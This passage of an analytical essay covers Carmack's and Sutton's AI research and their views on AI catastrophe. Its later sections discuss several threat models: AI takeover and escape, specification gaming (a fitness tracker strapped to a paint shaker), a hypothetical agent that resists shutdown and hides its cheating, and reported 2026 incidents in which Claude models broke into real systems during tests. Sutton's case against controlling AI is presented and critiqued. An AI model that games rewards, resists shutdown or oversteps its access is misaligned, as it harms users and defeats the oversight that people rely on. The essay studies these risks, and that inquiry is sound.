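This is good evidence for part of Sutton's case. Two supposedly identical machines differed enough to impair a learned skill, and further learning helped to restore it. But Javed and colleagues left for future work a comparison with agents trained in simulation. An agent that had practised on many slightly different simulated joysticks might not have needed the extra learning.

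The agent also learned only one game per run, which avoided a problem Carmack had emphasised the year before. People who have played dozens of games pick up the next one faster, but Carmack pointed out that Gato, a DeepMind system trained on hundreds of tasks, learned a new Atari game better from scratch than by building on what it knew. He wrote "Don't play like an idiot at the start" and proposed a benchmark in which one agent would play about eight games in turn, repeat the set three times, and be scored only on the last round. An agent that forgot each game while learning the next would do badly. The *Physical Atari* experiments did not include such a test.

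Javed and colleagues used fairly conventional deep learning for this. Their agent learned from 16 examples at a time, 12 of them drawn at random from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. It adjusted most of its weights with a version of Adam, a standard training method. A month after the paper appeared, two of its five authors left Keen to work on replacing methods like these.

### Sutton's departure and Oak Lab

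Sutton and Javed announced on 13 July 2026 that they were leaving Keen to found Oak Lab. The date comes from BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, published the next day. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, the company is in Toronto.

The parting seems to have been friendly. Sutton praised Carmack and said he and Javed wanted to follow "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence", as quoted in The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. He wrote that Oak Lab, like Keen, believed in reinforcement learning and in intelligence that a system gains from experience as it runs. They differed over deep learning, which Sutton thought needed "not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas".

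None of the three outlets quoted Carmack, so his side of the disagreement comes from earlier statements. In 2023 he thought the deep learning tools of the previous decade would almost certainly lead to AGI. By 2025 he was less sure, and asked in his slides, "Are neural nets and backprop even the right thing?" But he also wrote that the Adam optimizer was "still very hard to beat", and Oak Lab's first research post described an attempt to beat methods of that kind.

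Suppose a program predicts tomorrow's temperature from 100 readings, only five of which are relevant. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method for training neural networks, changes the weights on all 100 after each error, so the weights on the 95 irrelevant readings keep changing by chance. A smaller step size would reduce these changes, but the program would then learn more slowly from the five relevant readings.

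Sutton's 1992 algorithm, IDBD (incremental delta-bar-delta), learns a separate step size for each input. In its original form, for a program that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the two main updates are:

log αᵢ ← log αᵢ + θδ*x*ᵢ*h*ᵢ

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ + αᵢδ*x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is an input, *w*ᵢ its weight and αᵢ its step size. The prediction error is δ, θ is a small constant, and *h*ᵢ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight. If the new correction, δ*x*ᵢ, points in the same direction as the recent changes, those changes were too small and the step size grows. If it points the other way, they were too large and the step size shrinks. With a correction of 0.5, a record of 0.2 and θ at 0.1, the logarithm of the step size rises by 0.01, which makes the step size about 1 per cent larger. Over time, useful inputs get large step sizes and useless ones hardly affect the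 prediction.

Adam also sets a separate step size for each weight, but bases it on how large the recent corrections were, not on whether they agreed over time. NetworkIDBD extends Sutton's method to neural networks. The Next Web reported that in Oak Lab's tests it learned the real pattern in data where noise overwhelmed SGD. Separate step sizes should help most with such data. A better test of the disagreement with Keen would be to run NetworkIDBD on the Atari robot against the agent that uses Adam and a replay buffer.

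According to The Next Web, Oak Lab's long-term goal is a trillion-parameter agent that keeps learning and planning as it runs, yet uses only 20 watts, about as much as a human brain. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this was impossible at present, because just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts, but he thought it could be possible in five to ten years. In support, Sutton said that computers double in performance every 18 months, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 in ten years. That rate does give a hundredfold gain in ten years, but only a tenfold gain in five. If each doubling took three years, the gain over ten years would also be only tenfold. Javed hoped that better algorithms would further reduce the power needed.

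### Where the forecast stands in December 2026

Keen has four years left to produce its prototype, and it now looks unlikely to succeed. Its best published agent is still far from matching a toddler. It learns a single Atari game, relies on special markers to signal rewards, and plays worse on another copy of the same robot. Keen has also lost the man who was to lead its research. Sutton's own timetable gives little reason for more optimism, since the continual deep learning he still hoped to get working is only the second of the Alberta Plan's twelve steps. Missing the goal would not count heavily against Carmack's judgement, since he put his chance of success at only a couple of per cent.

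Carmack's looser prediction, that something big and important would be visible by 2029 to 2031, has already come true. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude surely qualifies. The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified it in November 2026, about three years before the earliest date Carmack gave. It came from the kind of system that he and Sutton had chosen not to build.

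The 60 per cent forecast is harder to score. Many people would call the LLMs of 2026 intelligent, and the best of them far exceed ordinary human ability in mathematics. But Carmack also required a being that most people recognise as conscious, and there is no agreed test for that. In the same interview he distinguished the "oracular amount of knowledge" that AI already had from the continuous, learning mind of a co-worker, which it lacked. His toddler could not multiply, but it could learn from everyone it met. LLMs do not learn this way, because ordinary use leaves their weights unchanged, even when they help prove a famous theorem. By Carmack's 2023 standard, the signs of life have not yet appeared, although AI has gone far beyond a toddler in almost everything that can be written down.

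## Carmack's and Sutton's views on AI catastrophe, and the replies

Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, called Carmack and Sutton "optimistic about AI's future" in its press release about the partnership. No known quotation from the Edmonton event mentions extinction or any other catastrophe, and Amii did not list risk among the topics of Carmack's fireside chat that evening. Amii published no transcript with its video, so the subject may have come up without a reporter mentioning it.

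Both men discussed AI catastrophe outside the announcement, and they were optimistic for different reasons. Carmack thought AI would develop slowly enough for people to deal with problems as they arose. Sutton expected AI to take over from humanity eventually, and thought people should welcome that.

### Carmack's case against a sudden take-off

In a "fast take-off", an AI system improves or spreads so quickly that people have no time to react. Carmack told Lex Fridman in a 2022 podcast interview, *John Carmack*, that he did not find this "a credible position". He gave the interview in the week he signed a term sheet with Keen's investors.

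His main argument was about hardware. He expected the first human-level system to need thousands of GPUs. Nobody can rent hundreds of clusters that size at short notice, and a new data centre takes years to build. He had heard of engineers who spent a month rewiring a single network.

Carmack called the idea of an AI escaping onto the internet and seizing other computers "clearly nonsense". He argued that even a perfect hacker can open network connections only at a limited rate, and that the AI would gain little from the computers it seized because its developers would have designed it for particular chips connected in a particular way. When Fridman suggested that it might spread across billions of phones, Carmack replied that a million phones on a mobile network might run it at a thousandth of the speed of a thousand GPUs in a warehouse, far slower than human thought.

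He therefore considered work on safety premature. He said people should start on it when somebody had built the equivalent of a toddler with learning disabilities. Engineers could then try different ways of teaching the system and undo any changes that went badly. He acknowledged the opposing view that societies are slow to agree and so need to start early. "Maybe that's true," he said, but he would not put his own money into it.

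Carmack has also commented on possible job losses, a less drastic harm. In an April 2025 post that Willison reproduced, Carmack said it was an open question whether AI would leave more or fewer jobs for game developers, but that refusing to use "power tools" to protect jobs was "not a winning strategy".

### Could gradual progress become sudden?

Carmack's point about networks is a good answer to scenarios in which an AI takes over the world instantly, but a weaker answer to those in which it spreads over several weeks, or stays in its own data centre and acts through the people and companies that use it.

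Carmack's own forecasts undermine the argument about hardware. He told Fridman that a human-level system might cost $1,000 an hour to run at first, but that the price would fall to a dollar an hour within a couple of decades. If that thousandfold gain came entirely from better chips, a system that first needed 3,000 GPUs would eventually need three. A trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts, which is Oak Lab's goal, would remove the hardware obstacle altogether.

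Carmack also thought that each of the few missing ideas would probably fit on the back of an envelope. If enough hardware already exists when somebody finds the last idea, progress could be slow for years and then jump. He expected the finished program to fit on a thumb drive, and agreed that a thief could steal it. The thief would still need a suitable data centre and time to educate the system, but AI companies have since built data centres much larger than the one Carmack described.

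AI already helps with AI research, and it may come to do most of it. Carmack looked forward to "universal remote workers" that could do any job a person does through a computer, which would include most AI research. He guessed that one installation might run 128 of them at once. If they found a way to run the same system with half the computing power, the installation could run 256 on the same chips. Progress would speed up if the larger team found the next improvement sooner. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and experiments also use computing power. It is not known whether these limits would outweigh the gain from a larger team. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote by a leading defender of the gradual view, makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

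Carmack's timetable also leaves little time for safety work. He told Fridman that once an AI comparable to a toddler existed, and an army of engineers and teachers were working on it, AGI was "gonna be a done deal". Safety research that began only then would have to keep pace with that huge effort to bring the AI to an adult's level.

### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Sutton's optimism did not depend on AI developing slowly. In a July 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). He gave his reasons to Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast:

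1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power would pass either to AI or to people who had used AI to augment themselves. Because the second outcome is possible, human extinction does not follow from his argument alone.

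Patel accepted all four claims, but some are better supported than others. People's failure to agree makes a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence unlikely, but governments could still influence which systems companies build. In 1987, countries with very different political systems agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, though this was easier because the chemicals had substitutes and were worth far less than AI.

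Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give AI agents safe motivations, thinks Sutton overlooks such middle options. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he wrote that Sutton seemed to see only two options: building superintelligence as fast as possible or setting up a permanent world dictatorship to prevent it. Byrnes thinks people could also try to build a superintelligence that cares about them.

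The claims about research are easier to accept. Levent Alpöge himself says Claude outpaced him in the last stages of the Riemann proof, so AI has passed the level of most human experts in at least part of mathematics.

The claim about power is less certain. It fits humans and chimpanzees fairly well, but the smartest people seldom run countries. Power also does not determine what its holder will do. Byrnes pointed out that working-age adults could band together to take their retired parents' possessions, but do not want to. Even if AI becomes the most powerful thing on Earth, what happens to people will depend on its goals, and none of Sutton's four claims is about those.

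### Is succession something to welcome?

Sutton told Patel that people had been trying to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and that building one would be a great success. He described a history of the universe in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life, which spreads by copying itself. Parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works, he said, but designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. He thought humanity should be proud of starting this new stage of the universe. He said people could choose to see AIs as their offspring or be horrified by them.

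Sutton went further in an interview with Jacobin. "Biological extinction, that's not the point," he said, adding that human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

Carmack made a forecast, which a sudden take-off would prove wrong, but Sutton also made a judgement about what is worth preserving, which evidence about how fast AI advances cannot settle. Someone might accept all of Sutton's predictions and still object that they want their children to live, whatever happens to intelligence in general.

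Sutton does not seem to want people to die out, however. He opened his 2025 talk on the Oak architecture by saying that superintelligent agents would be good for the world. In 2026, a Sequoia Capital interviewer asked him whether humans would become irrelevant if his plans succeeded. "I don't think that's true at all," he said, and predicted that the world would become more interesting for them. Byrnes noted that Sutton denies arguing for human extinction. Byrnes suggested that Sutton might consider extinction bad, but less bad than a dictatorship that prevented superintelligence forever.

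Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, was much harsher. Responding to Sutton and to Google's co-founder Larry Page, he told Jacobin that what they wanted was "playing dice with humanity's future". He thought governments should make it a crime to try to build AI systems that could overpower people and were designed to have self-interest.

Even if succession is inevitable, people need not welcome it, and they can still prepare to limit the harm. Sutton accepted that succession could turn out well or badly, but encouraged people to think positively about it, partly because he considered the present state of the world "pretty bad". Patel replied that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was on offer. He didn't think calling AIs our offspring helped much, since we would also worry about handing power to a future generation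 of Nazis.

Sutton answered that most people have never had much say over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. He said that if everyone tries to make the whole future go their way, they will come into conflict, so they would do better to work on their own goals and look after their families. That is a sensible warning about grand plans, but looking after a family includes caring whether it will survive, which a bad succession would threaten.

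He added that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the change being inevitable. People could choose to augment themselves, but anyone who did not want to live under more powerful minds would have no way to refuse.

His hope that people will understand designed minds also conflicts with his research plan. He told Sequoia Capital that "no one can say what the right abstractions are", because they depend on the agent's world and the agent has to learn them. The agent's designers would understand its learning rules but might not know what it had come to believe or want.

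### Cooperation instead of control

Sutton proposes that people live alongside AI rather than control it. At a University of Toronto conference in 2023, he argued that people cooperate despite having different goals, and that AI agents could do the same. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat reported that Sutton wanted people to treat some AIs more as citizens than as tools, but not systems such as self-driving cars. Sutton thought it would be unethical to keep powerful AIs as slaves, and warned that they might assert themselves anyway.

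In the abstract for a later talk, *The future of AI*, he extended the argument to politics. He wrote that in dealing with AI, as with people, "we should avoid centralized control based on fear/safety and seek decentralized cooperation."

At the Toronto conference, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google offered Sutton some historical support, saying there were virtually no recorded cases of smarter beings exterminating less intelligent ones. Byrnes pointed to the European conquest of the Americas. The Europeans could have gained from peaceful trade, but they could gain more by killing or enslaving people and taking what they had. They were not more intelligent than the people they conquered, so the example is about unequal power. It still counts against Sutton, who expects AI to become much more powerful than people.

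People also have reasons to cooperate that an AI might lack. Most people care how others feel and want to fit in, even when they could get away with cheating. Byrnes argued that an agent without such feelings would cooperate only as long as it benefited from doing so.

As a compromise, Patel pointed to parents, who do not plan their children's whole lives but try to teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel did not think so, but said this had never stopped parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton did not object to teaching general principles.

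This narrows the disagreement. Someone can oppose central control over all AI and still want each developer to be careful about the values it gives its own agents. Developers can't avoid that responsibility in reinforcement learning, because somebody has to decide what the agent is rewarded for.

### The problem of choosing a reward

In a 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Sutton proposed that agents learn mainly from their own experience. They suggested basing rewards on measurements of the world, such as profits, exam results or energy use. If a user asked an agent to "improve my fitness", for example, the system would calculate a reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and steps.

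Byrnes used this example to show how such a reward could go wrong. Suppose the reward is the number of steps the user's tracker records that day, in thousands, plus the hours they sleep. If the agent persuades the user to walk 8,000 steps and sleep for seven hours, the reward is 8 + 7 = 15. If it gets somebody to strap the tracker to a paint shaker, which registers 60,000 steps, the reward is 60 + 7 = 67. The reward is more than four times as large, but the user is no fitter. Researchers call this specification gaming.

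A powerful agent could do more harmful things. Byrnes imagined one that forced its user to exercise under threat of death and stopped anyone from switching it off, because it would earn no more reward once it was off.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar point in *AI: What If We Succeed?*. He compared a machine that pursues a fixed objective to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. An AI told to prevent climate change might do so by getting rid of people.

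Silver and Sutton proposed that the system adjust its reward according to how satisfied users say they are, rather than pursue a fixed objective. In the fitness example, a user who discovers the paint shaker might deduct 100 points, leaving the agent with −33. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that if a system set out to cover the world in paperclips, people would become distressed, and the system would notice and change course. He did not claim to "have the answers" and thought that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

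Byrnes replied that the agent can also avoid the penalty by hiding the paint shaker, and that it might earn even more by forcing the user to report satisfaction. User feedback is another measurement the agent can manipulate.

One answer to Byrnes is that a young agent would be bad at this, so it would get caught trying a clumsy trick and learn not to do it again. Byrnes agreed that this kind of correction works today. In the racing game *Coast Runners*, an AI-controlled boat collected points by going round in circles while on fire, and developers can fix that sort of behaviour by changing the reward or the game. But he expected the method to fail once an agent could plan well enough to foresee the correction and work around it. Whether he is right depends partly on whether getting caught teaches the agent to dislike cheating or only to hide it better.

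A well-chosen reward might not be enough either. Agents like Sutton's make plans using a value function, whose estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes gave the example of people who refuse an addictive drug. The drug would be highly rewarding, but they have learned to value other things and do not want to become addicts. Refusing is good for them, but a developer might not want an agent that has learned to pursue something other than its reward.

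Continual learning would make this harder to manage, since an agent could pass a safety test and then learn different goals. Sutton described a version of this danger to Patel, in which an AI sends out copies of itself to learn and then absorbs what they bring back. The new knowledge might contain viruses or "hidden goals" that could take over the AI's mind, and he expected this to become a major concern. He was thinking of the danger to the AI, but people who depended on it would be in danger too.

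Byrnes has a strong case that Silver and Sutton have not solved the problem. Nobody has yet built an agent of this kind powerful enough to test, so he has a weaker case for being "all-but-certain" that one that seemed friendly would only be pretending. He thinks a safe design probably exists, but that nobody has found it.

### The break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by pursuing their tasks and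 discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they were doing.

The incidents show that a capable system can do real damage while pursuing a task people gave it, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. They are not evidence of a fast take-off, because the models broke into particular systems and did not spread across the internet. This is consistent with what Carmack told Fridman.

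They also give little evidence of how an agent of the kind Keen proposed would behave, because Claude is an LLM. Byrnes argued in 2025 that LLMs pick up many of their habits, including kindness, by imitating human writing. He therefore thought an LLM's friendly behaviour was some evidence that it really was friendly, although further reinforcement learning could weaken the effect. An agent that learned almost entirely from its own experience would not start with those habits. If Byrnes is right, the independence from human data that Sutton values could make his agents more dangerous than LLMs.

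The incidents count more against Carmack's view of when safety work should start. AI systems have already broken into real computers, but no one has built the toddler-level AI he was waiting for, so by his 2022 standard it would still be too early to start.
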